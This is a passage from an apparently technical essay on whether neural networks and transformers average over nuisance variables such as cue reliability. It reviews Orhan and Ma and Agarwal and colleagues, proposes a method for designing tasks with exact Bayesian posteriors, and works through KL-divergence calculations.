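To check that simple shortcuts could not do as well, Orhan and Ma compared the networks with reference models that ignore differences in reliability. Suppose two populations give cues to the same location, one with 4 spikes centred on 0° and the other with 12 spikes centred on 20°. Weighting each cue by its spikes gives (4 × 0 + 12 × 20)/16 = 15°, which is the best estimate if the prior is flat. The reference model computes the correct estimate from each cue but weights the two equally, which gives 10°. In the classification tasks, the reference models use one common reliability for all inputs. Orhan and Ma chose its value to make the models as accurate as possible.

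The reference models fell well short of optimal performance in most tasks, but Orhan and Ma point out that the models for continuous tasks already marginalize over the gain. Within one population, the spike-weighted mean is the best estimate whatever the gain is, so averaging over possible gains leaves it unchanged. The models go wrong afterwards, when they combine the cues. Beating them therefore shows that a network uses reliability, but not that it marginalizes.

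Nature Communications' *Peer Review File* (2017) shows that this point was added to the paper during revision. The revised draft replaced the claim that near-optimal performance required "truly probabilistic inference" with the claim that it requires taking the reliabilities into account. A sharper comparison would have used models that fix the nuisance variable at its average or most probable value.

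The coordinate transformation task does not even test whether a network uses reliability, because the best estimate is the sum of the two directions no matter how reliable each one is. A network trained to output only that estimate can do so without computing the estimate's precision.

Two further experiments are more informative about marginalization. In one, Orhan and Ma varied the coherence c of a moving stimulus, which changes both the height of each tuning curve and its baseline:

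average response = c f(s) + (1 − c) β

Orhan and Ma chose the baseline β so that the population's mean response was the same at every coherence c, which prevented a network from inferring reliability by counting spikes. Unlike a simple gain, c also does not cancel from the posterior over s. In the other experiment, contrast changed the neurons' preferred speeds as well as their peak responses. The networks came close to the optimum in both experiments. A referee for Nature Communications objected that these were variations on one scheme, and that a brain might encode reliability quite differently, for instance with separate neurons for the mean and the variance. Orhan and Ma weakened their claim in response.

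### How the hidden layer keeps track of uncertainty

A network trained to output a posterior mean could discard the width of the posterior. To test this, Orhan and Ma took the hidden layer from a network trained on two cues, froze its weights and put it in a larger network with a third input population. They then trained the rest of the larger network to combine all three cues.

The width matters for this new task. With the first two populations centred on 0° and 20° as before, spike counts of 4 and 12 give a combined estimate of 15°, and so do counts of 1 and 3. If the third population fires 16 spikes centred on 25°, the correct answer is 20° in the first case and 23° in the second. If the frozen layer passed on only the 15° estimate, the network could not get both right. The larger networks came close to the optimum, so the frozen layer must have preserved much of the information about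 width. The same was true when the transplanted layer came from a network trained on coordinate transformation. These two combined problems bring the number of tasks to nine.

The coordinate result is especially relevant here because Beck and colleagues introduced division to compute the precision of a sum. But if the frozen layer kept the two original precisions separately, the newly trained units after it could have learned to approximate g₁g₂/(g₁ + g₂) from them. The transplant therefore shows that the information survives in the frozen layer, but not where the network computes the precision of the sum.

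Orhan and Ma then examined how the hidden layer encodes this information. In the coordinate network, average hidden activity barely changed with input strength (correlation 0.09), but the sparsity of that activity, meaning how far it is concentrated in a few strongly active units, rose with input strength (correlation 0.81). This can happen because most of the trained connections into the hidden layer were negative and the average bias was positive, so a stronger input pushed many units below zero, while the greater spread of inputs made the remaining units respond more strongly.

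Orhan and Ma's formula for the average response shows how the two effects can cancel. Suppose the input to a hidden unit averages −⅔ per unit of gain, the bias averages 4/3, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Raising the gain from 1 to 3 then reduces the share of active units from 68% to 42%, but the average response is 0.96 at both gains.

In causal inference, visual search and demixing, where the correct input to the output unit depends strongly on the gain, the average hidden activity, rather than its sparsity, carried most of the information about uncertainty. When Orhan and Ma replaced the linear output for continuous tasks with one that divided by total hidden activity, this information also shifted from the sparsity to the average activity. The referee asked whether the sparsity result meant much if nobody knew which read-out the brain used, and Orhan and Ma replied that neuroscientists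 commonly assume a linear one. The read-out of an artificial network is known, so anyone probing one can take into account that the code for uncertainty may depend on whether the read-out includes a division.

### Do the hidden weights need training?

An even simpler design, described in the conference poster *Marginalization in Random Nonlinear Neural Networks*, draws the weights into a hidden layer of sigmoid units at random from a normal distribution and trains only the output weights. These networks performed coordinate transformations with little loss of information, except when the inputs were highly uncertain and the population responses were weak. *Inference by Reparameterization in Neural Population Codes* (2016) similarly reports that several nonlinearities that act on one neuron at a time marginalize as well as products followed by divisive normalization do.

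Orhan and Ma had much worse results with random hidden layers. In cue combination, random networks with as many units as the trained ones had a fractional RMSE above 100%. The two findings may be compatible, because Orhan and Ma used low gains in that task, and the poster also reports trouble with weak, uncertain inputs. The two studies also used different units and training objectives. Orhan and Ma explain the poor performance with a theoretical result that approximation error shrinks as 1/n for n trained hidden units but only as 1/n^(2/d) for fixed ones, where d is the dimension of the problem. If d is 100, doubling the number of fixed units reduces the error by little more than 1%. These tasks can be done without division, but a network that does them efficiently without it seems to need a trained hidden layer.

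### What this means for transformers

A transformer's feed-forward layer has almost the same form as the networks Orhan and Ma used for continuous answers. Once attention has gathered the evidence at one position, a feed-forward layer could approximate the average over the nuisance variable. We therefore can't tell from accurate output whether attention, the feed-forward layers or both did the averaging. We can't tell from the presence of softmax either, because a standard transformer contains softmax even if it gives the plug-in answer.

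Orhan and Ma's hidden units received raw spike counts, whereas a transformer's feed-forward layer usually receives a vector that layer normalization has rescaled. Their result therefore carries over to transformers only if the precision is encoded in something other than the vector's length.

A transformer might still use division because it takes less computation or is easier to learn. The architecture already includes the softmax, so training only has to find suitable scores and values, whereas a feed-forward layer has to build its approximation piece by piece. Division also works at any scale. The ratio that gave 15° from 4 and 12 spikes also gives 15° from 4,000 and 12,000, while a ReLU network may fail far outside its training range.

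The evidence is mixed on whether networks without division need more units or more training. Orhan and Ma's networks needed far fewer units than the hand-built ones, but the hand-built networks are large because they multiply pairs of activities, and dividing by a shared total adds very little to their size. The 50-example result shows that a network can make fast progress on at least one simple task without division. On the other hand, the autoencoders of Martos and co-authors developed signatures of divisive normalization when the data had a shared scale, although a network can respond as if it divides without containing a unit that does so. A direct test would train otherwise identical networks with and without a division and compare their size, training time and accuracy at unfamiliar gains. Orhan and Ma's networks with a dividing read-out come closest to this, but the results reported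 for those networks concern the code for uncertainty.

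## How is a task built so that only marginalizing gives the right answer?

A network's accurate answers are evidence that it marginalizes only if no simpler rule would give the same answers. The experimenter can check this before training because she writes the program that generates the data. She can compute the correct answer for every input, along with the answers that the plug-in and best-guess rules would give. The test proposed below combines steps that several published experiments use separately. The figures in its worked examples are calculated, not measured on trained networks.

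### The recipe

1. Choose a prior for the target and a prior for the nuisance variable, and draw the two independently for each sequence.
2. Generate the observations from p(x | s, n). Draw new values of s and n for every sequence and never reuse one.
3. Compute the exact posterior of the target, using the same priors that generated the data.
4. Compute what each rival rule would answer, and check that the answers differ by much more than the error you expect from the network.
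5. Train the network with the target, or the next observation, as its only label.
6. Write down the predicted answers, then compare the network's output probabilities with them input by input.

*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) explains that a posterior, like the one computed in step 3, is correct by construction if it starts from the prior that generated the data, whatever that prior is. Only a programming mistake or a sampling algorithm that has not converged can make it wrong. Simulation catches most such mistakes. For example, if we simulate a million three-cue sequences from the earlier example, where the reliability is 0.9 or 0.6, about 252,500 should read +++, and the sign should be positive in 93.6% of those.

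If the nuisance variable has few values, the exact posterior can be computed by enumerating them. For continuous variables, a conjugate prior (one that keeps the posterior in the same family of distributions) gives a formula. In some tasks, counting is enough. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) uses functions that map 16 symbols to 16 symbols. The target is the kind of function, a rotation or an arbitrary permutation, and the nuisance variable is the particular function. Two input–output pairs that fit a rotation have probability 1/16 under the 16 rotations and 1/240 under the 16! permutations. With equal priors, the posterior probability of a rotation is therefore 15/16, or 0.938. A rule that compared only the best-fitting function of each kind would give 0.5, because both fit the pairs perfectly.

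When the exact prediction has no formula, the transformer has to be compared with a less reliable reference. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) uses the exact Bayesian predictor where it can, Markov chain Monte Carlo (a way of drawing samples from a posterior) where it can't, and strong conventional methods where the sampling fails to converge. Müller and colleagues faced a similar problem with smooth random curves whose smoothness and scale were unknown. They compared their transformer with one method that fits a single best guess for those quantities and another that samples them. By their measure, the transformer came closer to the true predictions than either method, so neither was accurate enough to measure the transformer's errors.

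Step 2 is meant to stop the network from memorizing answers. In one of their tasks, Agarwal and colleagues drew a new random matching of 20 symbols for each sequence, from about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible matchings. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) describes a design that instead draws a finite set of hidden values first, such as the biases of loaded dice, and generates every training sequence from that set. The answer that minimizes the loss is then the posterior over the dice in the set, so a posterior computed from the wider distribution the dice were drawn from would be the wrong reference.

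However, fresh draws do not prevent memorization in the cue task, since a network can handle ten cues by storing just eleven answers. A better version would start each sequence with a header that states the two candidate reliabilities, say 0.9 and 0.6, and draw new candidates every time. If the reliabilities run from 0.55 to 0.95 in steps of 0.01, there are 820 possible pairs. A large network might still store all 9,020 answers, so some pairs should be held out of training.

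### Inputs on which the rules disagree

Comparing a network's answers to the single cue + and the sequence ++− can show that it is not marginalizing. The plug-in rule treats every cue as 75% reliable, so the last two cues of ++− cancel and both inputs give 0.75. Marginalizing gives 0.75 for + but 0.682 for ++−, because the disagreement makes the lower reliability more likely. A network that gives the same answer to both inputs is not marginalizing, even if its loss is low. The best-guess answer for ++− is 0.600. A single + has no best-guess answer because one cue contains no evidence about reliability.

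The gap between the two answers grows as more cues cancel. The plug-in rule also gives 0.75 for +++−− and ++++−−−, while the marginalized answers fall to 0.637 and 0.615.

These inputs differ in length as well as in agreement, so lower confidence on longer sequences could also explain the network's answers. Comparing inputs that all have three cues avoids this problem. If a network used any one fixed reliability, its odds for +++ would be the cube of its odds for ++−. A network that outputs the correct 0.682 for ++− would then output 0.908 for +++, whereas the marginalized answer is 0.936, so no fixed reliability can produce both correct answers.

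For an even cleaner comparison, the header can vary how uncertain the reliability is while the cues stay identical. The pairs (0.9, 0.6) and (0.8, 0.7) have the same average, so the plug-in rule gives the same answer for both, which is 0.988 for seven + cues and three − cues. The marginalized answer is 0.865 for the first pair and 0.980 for the second.

### Is the test sensitive enough?

Whether a difference between two answers is usable depends on how large it is beside the network's own errors. The natural measure is the KL divergence of a rival's answer from the marginalized one, which is also the extra loss that the rival incurs. For a target with two values it is

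D = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

where p is the marginalized probability of + and q the rival's. For +++ and the plug-in rule, p = 0.936 and q = 0.964. The two terms are −0.041 and 0.055, and their sum is about 0.014 bits. A network whose own divergence from the exact answer is around 0.014 bits can't be classified with this input, since its error is as large as the difference between the hypotheses.

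The table gives the same calculation for other inputs, with candidate reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.6.

| Cues | Marginalized | Plug-in | Best guess | Divergence of plug-in (bits) | Divergence of best guess (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ++− | 0.682 | 0.750 | 0.600 | 0.017 | 0.021 |
| +++ | 0.936 | 0.964 | 0.999 | 0.014 | 0.27 |
| Seven +, three − | 0.865 | 0.988 | 0.835 | 0.30 | 0.005 |
| Eight +, two − | 0.967 | 0.999 | above 0.999 | 0.10 | 0.41 |

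With seven + cues out of ten, the plug-in rule is easy to rule out but the best guess is not, because the cues have made a reliability of 0.6 much more likely than 0.9. With eight, the two reliabilities are again close in probability, and the best guess gives a badly wrong answer. A test set needs inputs of both kinds. More cues do not always make a better test, because once they leave little doubt about the reliability, there is little left to average over.

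I would want the network's error to be at least ten times smaller than D, and preferably a hundred times smaller. Divergence grows roughly with the square of the difference in probability, so a network with a tenth of the plug-in rule's divergence is still about a third of the way from the marginalized answer to the plug-in answer, if it errs in that direction.

Comparing the network's probabilities directly with the exact ones avoids the sampling noise that comes from measuring error against labels. With labels, it would take about 2,200 sequences reading +++ for the average difference in loss between the two rules to reach three standard errors.

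Entropy error, another common measure, is on a different scale from KL divergence. At +++, the plug-in rule has an entropy error of 0.122 bits, nearly nine times its divergence. On the rotation task with integers as symbols, Dalal and colleagues report an average entropy error of 0.12 bits for a network with 2.8 million parameters and 0.005 bits for one with 152 million. At +++, an error of 0.12 bits would be about as large as the plug-in rule's, while an error of 0.005 bits would exclude that rule. Entropy error can also miss mistakes. Probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75 have the same entropy, so a network that got every sign backwards would have an entropy error of zero. Agarwal and colleagues call a match in entropy necessary but not sufficient, and also check the KL divergence.

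A network could do better than the plug-in rule without marginalizing, because training would favor whichever fixed reliability gives the lowest loss, even if it differs from the prior average of 0.75. On three-cue sequences the best fixed value is about 0.70, and using it would raise the average loss by less than 0.001 bits compared with marginalizing. A test should therefore compare marginalizing with the best fixed value, as Orhan and Ma did in their classification tasks.

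Spreading the candidate values further apart increases the loss from using a single fixed value. With reliabilities of 0.99 and 0.5, where 0.5 makes the cues worthless, the best fixed reliability loses about 0.025 bits on three cues. That average is still small, which is another reason to compare answers input by input. *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) shows how much the loss can depend on the setting. One alternative predictor in that paper only counts how often each token has occurred. When the current token appears for the first time, this predictor comes close to the exact one if successive tokens depend on each other weakly, but it loses 0.211 bits in one setting with strong dependence.

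A related problem is that a transformer and an exact Bayesian estimator may agree merely because both are close to the truth, as any sensible method would be. To guard against this, Cannella, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Universal priors*, chose cases in which the exact estimator makes large errors, much larger than its distance from the transformer. Matching an estimator's large errors is better evidence that the transformer approximates that particular estimator than matching its accurate estimates.

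### An unknown noise variance

Continuous observations allow a sharper test, because the shape of the predicted distribution also carries information. Suppose five numbers come from a Gaussian distribution with unknown mean and variance, and the task is to predict the sixth. The nuisance variable is the variance σ². Both rules compared here average over the unknown mean.

Let x̄ be the average of the five numbers and s² their sample variance. If σ² were known and the prior for the mean were flat, the sixth number would be Gaussian with mean x̄ and variance σ²(1 + 1/5). The 1/5 comes from uncertainty about the mean. A rule that sets σ² equal to s² would predict this Gaussian with s² in place of σ². Statisticians usually call that a plug-in prediction, but in the terms used here it is closer to a best guess, since s² comes from the observations.

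Marginalizing averages such Gaussians over the posterior of σ². The standard reference prior is flat in the mean and in the logarithm of the variance. Under this prior, the average depends on the sixth number only through its distance from x̄ in scale units:

t = (x₆ − x̄) / (s √1.2)

p(t) ∝ (1 + t²/4)^(−5/2)

This is Student's t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of observations. It has heavier tails than a Gaussian because five numbers can lie close together by chance and make the noise look smaller than it is. The t distribution puts 4.0% of its probability more than three units from the centre, compared with 0.27% for the Gaussian. The Gaussian's divergence from the marginalized prediction is 0.34 bits, about 24 times the gap at +++.

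A network could partly mask this difference by predicting a wider Gaussian. The best such Gaussian has twice the variance and puts 3.4% of its probability beyond three units, which is hard to distinguish from the t distribution's 4.0%. It still diverges from the t distribution by 0.12 bits. Beyond six units, the t distribution has 0.39% of its probability and the wider Gaussian has only 0.002%, so a tail test should use more than one threshold.

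The reference prior does not add up to a finite total, so training data cannot be drawn from it. An experimenter can instead use a conjugate prior, with an inverse-gamma distribution for the variance and, given the variance, a Gaussian for the mean. The prediction is again a t distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of observations plus twice the inverse-gamma shape parameter. With a shape of 1, the prediction has 4 degrees of freedom after two observations. After five observations it has 7, and the probability beyond three units has fallen to 2.0%. The test therefore works best early in the sequence.

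If a transformer outputs probabilities for tokens, the number line also has to be divided into bins. Agarwal and colleagues used 41 bins between −5 and 5 for a regression task in which the noise variance was fixed, so the prediction was Gaussian. If the variance is unknown, the bins must extend well past three scale units even in the noisiest sequences, or they will leave out the tails that distinguish the two rules.

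### Which nuisance variable to choose

The part of a transformer that does the averaging depends on the nuisance variable. The last column of the table gives hypotheses about where to look for it, based on what each component can compute.

| Nuisance variable | How to compute the exact answer | Component it would mainly test |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the cues | Sum over the candidate reliabilities | Attention for gathering the cues, feed-forward layers for the averaging |
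| Common scale of the observations | Conjugate prior, or a sum over a grid | Layer normalization |
| Position of the relevant token | Sum over positions | The softmax in attention |
| Path through hidden states | Step-by-step recursion | Attention and feed-forward layers working together across depth |
| Relabelling of the symbols | Sum over relabellings, or counting | Attention that matches tokens by identity |

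An unknown position is the most direct test of softmax, because the head can attend to exactly the values of the nuisance variable. Suppose that one of three cues reports the sign with 90% reliability and the other two are coin flips. Each cue has a tag that gives noisy evidence about whether it is the relevant one. The tags give the three positions probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the cues read +−−. The probability of a positive sign is then

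0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.58

A network that uses only the most probable position would answer 0.9, a divergence of 0.50 bits. One that weights all positions equally would answer 0.37 and choose the wrong sign. An attention head that used the tag probabilities as its weights could compute the correct answer itself. The tags must be ambiguous for the task to test marginalization. In the associative recall task of Agarwal and colleagues, a probe matches exactly one stored pair, so the network has to find the position but has nothing to average.

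If the observations share an unknown scale, the experimenter should choose carefully how to encode size, because layer normalization discards most of the information in a vector's length. The prior should also make some scales more likely than others. Otherwise the correct answer may not depend on the absolute scale, and a model that discards the scale would appear to marginalize over it.

When the nuisance variable is a hidden path, the exact posterior requires a sum over very many paths but is still easy to compute. In a hidden Markov model, an unseen state changes at random from step to step and produces the observations. A path is the sequence of these states, and with five states there are about 9.5 × 10¹³ paths of length 20. Agarwal and colleagues computed their reference with the forward algorithm, which doesn't list the paths. At each step it sums over the previous state, weights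 the result by the probability of the new observation and normalizes. The sums take roughly 500 multiplications over twenty steps. This task tests whether a network can update a posterior at each step, which computing a single average does not require.

With relabelling, the network must work out what the symbols mean in each sequence. In one of Feder and Urbanke's tasks, each of 16 labels stands for a pair of hidden coordinates that change independently, and every sequence uses a new assignment of labels to pairs. The exact predictor sums over all the assignments. An obvious alternative ignores the pairs and learns how often each label follows each other label. After 1,024 tokens, the exact predictor loses 0.038 bits per token relative to a predictor with complete knowledge of the source, and the alternative loses 0.124. The 0.086-bit difference is large enough to show which of the two predictors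 a well-trained network matches.

A network may fail a relabelling task because it can't use symbols that change between sequences, regardless of how well it can average. Dalal and colleagues included a control for this, in which the labels were still arbitrary but stayed the same in every sequence, so the network had no relabelling to infer.

The rules differ most when the nuisance variable has a few values that predict very different outcomes. *Diffusion Transformers are Provably Optimal In-context Generators* (2026) describes an image task in which a short context leaves the sign of a hidden transformation ambiguous, so the exact prediction has two peaks. In a simpler example, the output is 3 or −3, depending on the sign, plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. Before any evidence arrives, the marginalized prediction has peaks at both values. The plug-in rule averages the two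 signs to zero and predicts a single peak at 0, where outcomes are rare. Its divergence is more than 5 bits. Such a task is good for testing whether a network can represent several possibilities at once, but it requires less numerical accuracy than the cue task.

### A twin task in which the nuisance is revealed

A network can give the wrong answer because it fails to average or because it can't use the observations even when the nuisance variable is known. To tell these apart, the experimenter needs a twin task that has the same observations and format but states the value of the nuisance variable. The cue task's header normally lists two candidate reliabilities, and in the twin task it lists the true one twice. For +++, the correct answer in the twin task is 0.999 if the header lists 0.9 twice and 0.771 if it lists 0.6 twice.

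If the network gets the unambiguous versions right but answers 0.964 when the header reads 0.9 and 0.6, it is failing to handle the uncertainty. If it gets the unambiguous versions wrong, its answer to the ambiguous one is weak evidence about whether it marginalizes.

The experimenter can also use the twin to account for small errors in the network's answers. Suppose the network answers 0.99 and 0.78 in the two revealed cases. The posterior weights of the reliabilities are 0.723 and 0.277, so a network that correctly averaged its own answers would give 0.932 in the ambiguous case. The experimenter can compare the network's actual answer with 0.932 as well as with 0.936.

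The twin task can't replace the exact marginalized reference. In *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026) trained small transformers to tell apart two clusters of points when an unknown shift moved both. The transformers were about six percentage points less accurate than the benchmark, an oracle that knew the shift. Part of such a gap is unavoidable when the nuisance variable is unknown, and the oracle alone can't show how large that part is. In the three-cue task, a perfect marginalizer does 0.094 bits worse on average than an observer who knows the reliability. That difference is six times as large as the one by which the plug-in rule falls short of the marginalizer. Chaudhry and Gadkari list the choice between marginalization and plug-in estimation as a question for future work.

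*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) compares a transformer with two references, a Bayesian predictor that averages over task families and an oracle that knows the true family. The transformer's error follows the Bayesian predictor's and approaches the oracle's as the context grows. Only short contexts, where the two references differ, can show whether the transformer averages over families.

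The ordinary task and its twin should also differ only in what is hidden from the network. Feder and Urbanke studied versions of their task with known and with hidden label assignments, but the known version had 64 labels and the hidden one 16, so a difference between the results could come from the size of the task. Their other comparison better isolates the use of shared structure. Both versions have 64 tokens, and each token has its own distribution over what follows it. In one version, an unknown set of token preferences shapes all these distributions, so what follows one token gives information about what follows the others. In the control, those preferences are uniform and known, so the correct prediction when a token first appears is exactly uniform. A network that pooled information across tokens even when they share no unknown preferences would do worse on the control.

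### Held-out values and combinations

The meaning of a test on new values of the nuisance variable depends on whether the network can detect that the values are new. Without the header, a network trained on reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 cannot detect that a test sequence has a reliability of 0.75. The correct answer to +++ under its training prior is still 0.936, so giving that answer is not an error, even though the sign is positive in 96.4% of +++ sequences with the new reliability.

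With the header, the experimenter can leave the pair 0.85 and 0.65 out of training, keep other pairs that contain 0.85 or 0.65, and then check the network against the exact posterior for the missing pair. This tests a new combination of familiar values. Leaving out every pair that contains 0.72 tests a new value inside the familiar range. Orhan and Ma used the same idea when they trained on a few combinations of gains.

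Values outside the training range are a harder test, and a network that fails it may still marginalize accurately within the range. When Chaudhry and Gadkari used much larger shifts than those in training, the network's output followed the correct statistic less closely.

Sequence length needs the same care. Cannella and colleagues found that transformers tested on sequences longer than those in training behaved as if each observation counted for less than one, and for about half at twice the training length. They suggest that a transformer without information about position responds to the proportions of the different inputs, not to how many there are. In the cue task, such a network would treat ++++−− like ++− and answer 0.682 instead of the correct 0.746. An experimenter might mistake this failure to count for a failure to average over reliability. The simplest remedy is to train on every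 length used in the test, for example by asking for a prediction after each cue.

### Making the nuisance predictive, then decoupling it

The last control breaks the independence in step 1. The nuisance variable helps predict the target during training, but at test time this relationship disappears or reverses. *Do-JEPA* (2026) uses this design for world models, which are networks that learn to predict the effects of actions. In its training data, a hidden context creates a correlation of 0.95 between the nuisance variables and the actions, and the test data reverse this correlation. The benchmarks also include pairs of cases built to have identical physics.

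In the cue task, suppose that 90% of positive sequences in training have a reliability of 0.9 and 90% of negative ones have a reliability of 0.6. Disagreement among the cues is then evidence for a negative sign. The exact probability of a positive sign is 0.318 instead of 0.5 for +−, and 0.5 instead of 0.682 for ++−.

After the decoupling, a network that marginalizes perfectly under its training prior will still output 0.318 and 0.5. These outputs no longer match the frequencies in the test data, but the mismatch isn't evidence against marginalization. The experimenter therefore needs two reference posteriors, one for each prior. She should also train a second network on independent signs and reliabilities and give both networks the same cues. If both marginalize, their outputs should differ by the same amounts as the two reference posteriors.

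Decoupling is most useful for checking probes. If the network's information about the sign were perfect, a probe that reads only the sign would identify the reliability correctly 90% of the time in the coupled data, 50% when sign and reliability are independent, and 10% when the connection between them is reversed. A probe that reads the network's evidence about reliability should still follow the agreement among the cues.

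## Do transformers give the marginalized answer?

Small transformers come close to the marginalized answer on most of the known-posterior tasks researchers have given them, though how close depends on the measure. When they fail, the cause is often a step other than the averaging.

### Summing over hidden states

The hidden Markov task is the clearest case of averaging in Agarwal and colleagues' experiments, because inferring the unseen state behind the latest symbol requires summing over the possible values of the previous state.

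A smaller version with two states, A and B, shows the effect of the sum. Suppose the state stays the same with probability 0.9 at each step, and the symbols so far give A a probability of 0.6. Before the next symbol arrives, the probability of A is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. If that symbol has a probability of 0.2 in state A and 0.7 in state B, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of A to 0.116/(0.116 + 0.294) = 0.28. A best-guess rule, which treats the previous state as certainly A, starts from 0.9 instead of 0.58 and ends at 0.72, so it picks A even though B is more probable.

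The full task has five states and five symbols. For every sequence, Agarwal and colleagues draw new probabilities for moving between states and for emitting each symbol in each state. A header of ten tokens encodes both sets of probabilities, and 20 symbols follow. The network's input therefore includes the rules of the process but not the sequence of states.

The paper describes the training target as the next symbol in its theoretical section, but as the current state in its account of the experiment. These targets have different posteriors and entropies. Computing either posterior requires a sum over the hidden states, so either target would test marginalization, but anyone repeating the experiment would need to know which one was used.

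It is also unclear which first-state probabilities the exact reference uses. These probabilities are also drawn at random, but the header as described does not include them. If the reference used them, it would have information that the network lacks, and the tiny errors reported below would be impossible. Either the header contains more than the description mentions, or the reference starts from the average of these probabilities, which is uniform.

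A nine-layer transformer had an entropy error of 0.000075 bits on sequences of 20 symbols, the length it was trained on. The error rose to 0.0125 bits at 30 symbols and 0.0288 bits at 50. Training runs from five random seeds gave nearly identical curves. Agarwal and colleagues see no jump in the error after the twentieth symbol and conclude that the network learned a step-by-step procedure that works at any position.

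The averages suggest a sharper change. Because the network predicts as it reads, its answers for the first 20 symbols don't depend on the length of the sequence. Symbols 21 to 30 must therefore have an average error of about 0.037 bits, 500 times the average within the training length. Some deterioration is unsurprising, since the network used a learned vector for each position and training never adjusted the vectors for later positions. The error is still small, but it is evidence that the network's procedure carries over to longer sequences only approximately, rather than performing exact inference at any length.

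### Matching the entropy and matching the posterior

The two-state example shows that a small entropy error is weaker evidence that a transformer marginalizes than a small divergence is. The correct and best-guess answers favour opposite states, and the KL divergence between them is 0.59 bits, but their entropies differ by only 0.004 bits.

On the hidden Markov task, Agarwal and colleagues report an average KL divergence of 0.00011 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits) and an average total variation distance of 0.018. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities.

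These two figures cannot both be right. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the divergence in nats, which here is 0.0074. The entropy error also looks too small compared with these figures. Moving 1% of the probability from one outcome to another that is half as likely changes the entropy by about 0.01 bits, more than a hundred times the reported error. The entropy error could be this small if the entropies were averaged over many sequences before the comparison, because errors in opposite directions would cancel.

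Even a total variation distance of 0.018 would put the network close to the exact posterior. The result supports good agreement, but not agreement to the fourth decimal place.

### Which other networks manage the sum?

Agarwal and colleagues trained three other kinds of network on the same task. Mamba is a recurrent network in which each input determines what stays in its running state. An LSTM is an older recurrent design with learned gates. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a deep feed-forward network that receives the whole sequence at once. The table's last column gives results for a task in which the network learns a random matching of 20 symbols from examples.

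| Network | Parameters | Entropy error, hidden states (bits) | Entropy error, matching (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2.7 million | 0.049 | 0.007 |
| Mamba | 3.8 million | 0.024 | 0.010 |
| LSTM | 4.8 million | 0.411 | 0.009 |
| MLP | 2.7 million | 0.40 | 1.85 |

The transformer in this comparison had about 650 times the error of the nine-layer one. Agarwal and colleagues call the less accurate model smaller, though they report about 2.7 million parameters for both. Nine layers of the width they state would have about 7 million, so the nine-layer transformer may indeed have been larger.

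Mamba does not use softmax attention and was more accurate than this transformer, so softmax attention is not necessary for summing over hidden states, although a transformer may still rely on it. Layer normalization is not sufficient, because the MLP had it and failed.

The LSTM and the MLP failed to learn the task, but this does not show that they are incapable of the computation. An LSTM with 256 numbers in its hidden state has ample room for five probabilities, and Agarwal and colleagues limit their conclusion to their own training procedure. The MLP's failure is also consistent with Orhan and Ma's results, in which feed-forward networks marginalized well. The rules of Orhan and Ma's tasks stayed the same throughout training, whereas this MLP had to read new transition probabilities from the header of every sequence.

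Agarwal and colleagues also tested whether their transformer depends on how the states are numbered. They permuted the numbering in both sets of probabilities, which leaves the process unchanged, and the entropy error stayed almost the same. This is a mild test because the training data already contain every numbering equally often, so a network with tiny errors on new sequences should also have tiny errors on renumbered ones. A stricter test would directly compare the output distributions before and after renumbering, instead of their errors.

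### What the ablations and probes found

In an ablation on the hidden Markov task, Agarwal and colleagues trained a version of the transformer with no attention in its top two layers. Its entropy error was 0.0016 bits at 20 symbols, 0.555 at 30 and 1.79 at 50. They conclude that late attention matters little within the training length but is needed to keep the estimate stable beyond it.

The figure for 50 symbols is odd. If the first 20 symbols keep their small error, the error on the remaining 30 must average about 3.0 bits, but the entropies of two distributions over five outcomes can differ by at most log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. The network may have given probability to tokens that cannot occur at those positions, such as header tokens. It clearly broke down on unfamiliar lengths, but this is little evidence of how the intact network sums over states. This version trained without late attention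 from the start, so the experiment shows that a network can learn the 20-symbol task without it, though the intact network may still use it.

On the matching task, removing any one layer raised the entropy error more than tenfold. Removing one particular head in the first layer did far more damage than removing any other head, while many later heads were partly redundant. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that this first-layer head sets up a separate slot for each hypothesis, which the later layers then rule in or out. They say that removing a layer has the same effect on the hidden Markov task, but they show ablation results only for matching.

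The matching task limits what the ablations reveal about marginalization. After 17 pairs, three outputs remain unused. Six complete matchings fit the evidence, and summing over them gives each unused output a probability of 1/3. A network can get the same answer by ruling out the used outputs, without weighing the possible matchings. The crucial head may only detect which symbols have already appeared.

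Their evidence about the geometry of the first layer is weaker still. Perpendicular keys would let attention look up each symbol separately, so they measured the average absolute cosine between keys, which would then be zero. It was 0.052 in the matching network and 0.061 in the hidden Markov one, compared with 0.082 and 0.079 for random vectors. But random vectors of the stated dimensions, 192 and 256, should average about 0.058 and 0.050. By that standard, the matching network's keys are only slightly closer to perpendicular than random vectors, and the hidden Markov network's keys are less perpendicular than random vectors.

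The most relevant finding for marginalization comes from Agarwal and colleagues' linear probes. They trained each probe to predict the entropy of the exact posterior from the residual stream just before an attention or feed-forward layer, then applied the same probe just after that layer and measured how its error changed. They report that the error fell most across feed-forward layers, and conclude that these layers do most of the numerical updating while attention mainly moves information between positions. This is consistent with Orhan and Ma's work, in which networks' hidden layers marginalized without any attention.

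However, the plot's caption describes both negative and positive changes as improvements, so the sign of the effect needs checking. The probes also test only for the entropy, which can stay the same while the posterior changes.

A linear probe on Mamba's last layer explained only 40% of the variance in the posterior entropy, although the entropy of the network's output was within 0.024 bits of the correct value. The layer must therefore have contained the information in a form that a linear probe could not recover. A poor probe score is thus weak evidence that a layer lacks the posterior.

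### Summing over every rule in a class

Dalal and colleagues (two of whom also wrote the hidden Markov study) tested transformers on a task that requires a different sum. The model must judge from examples whether a hidden rule is a rotation, which moves each of the n symbols the same number of places around a circle, or an arbitrary permutation. To do this, it has to sum over all the rules in each class.

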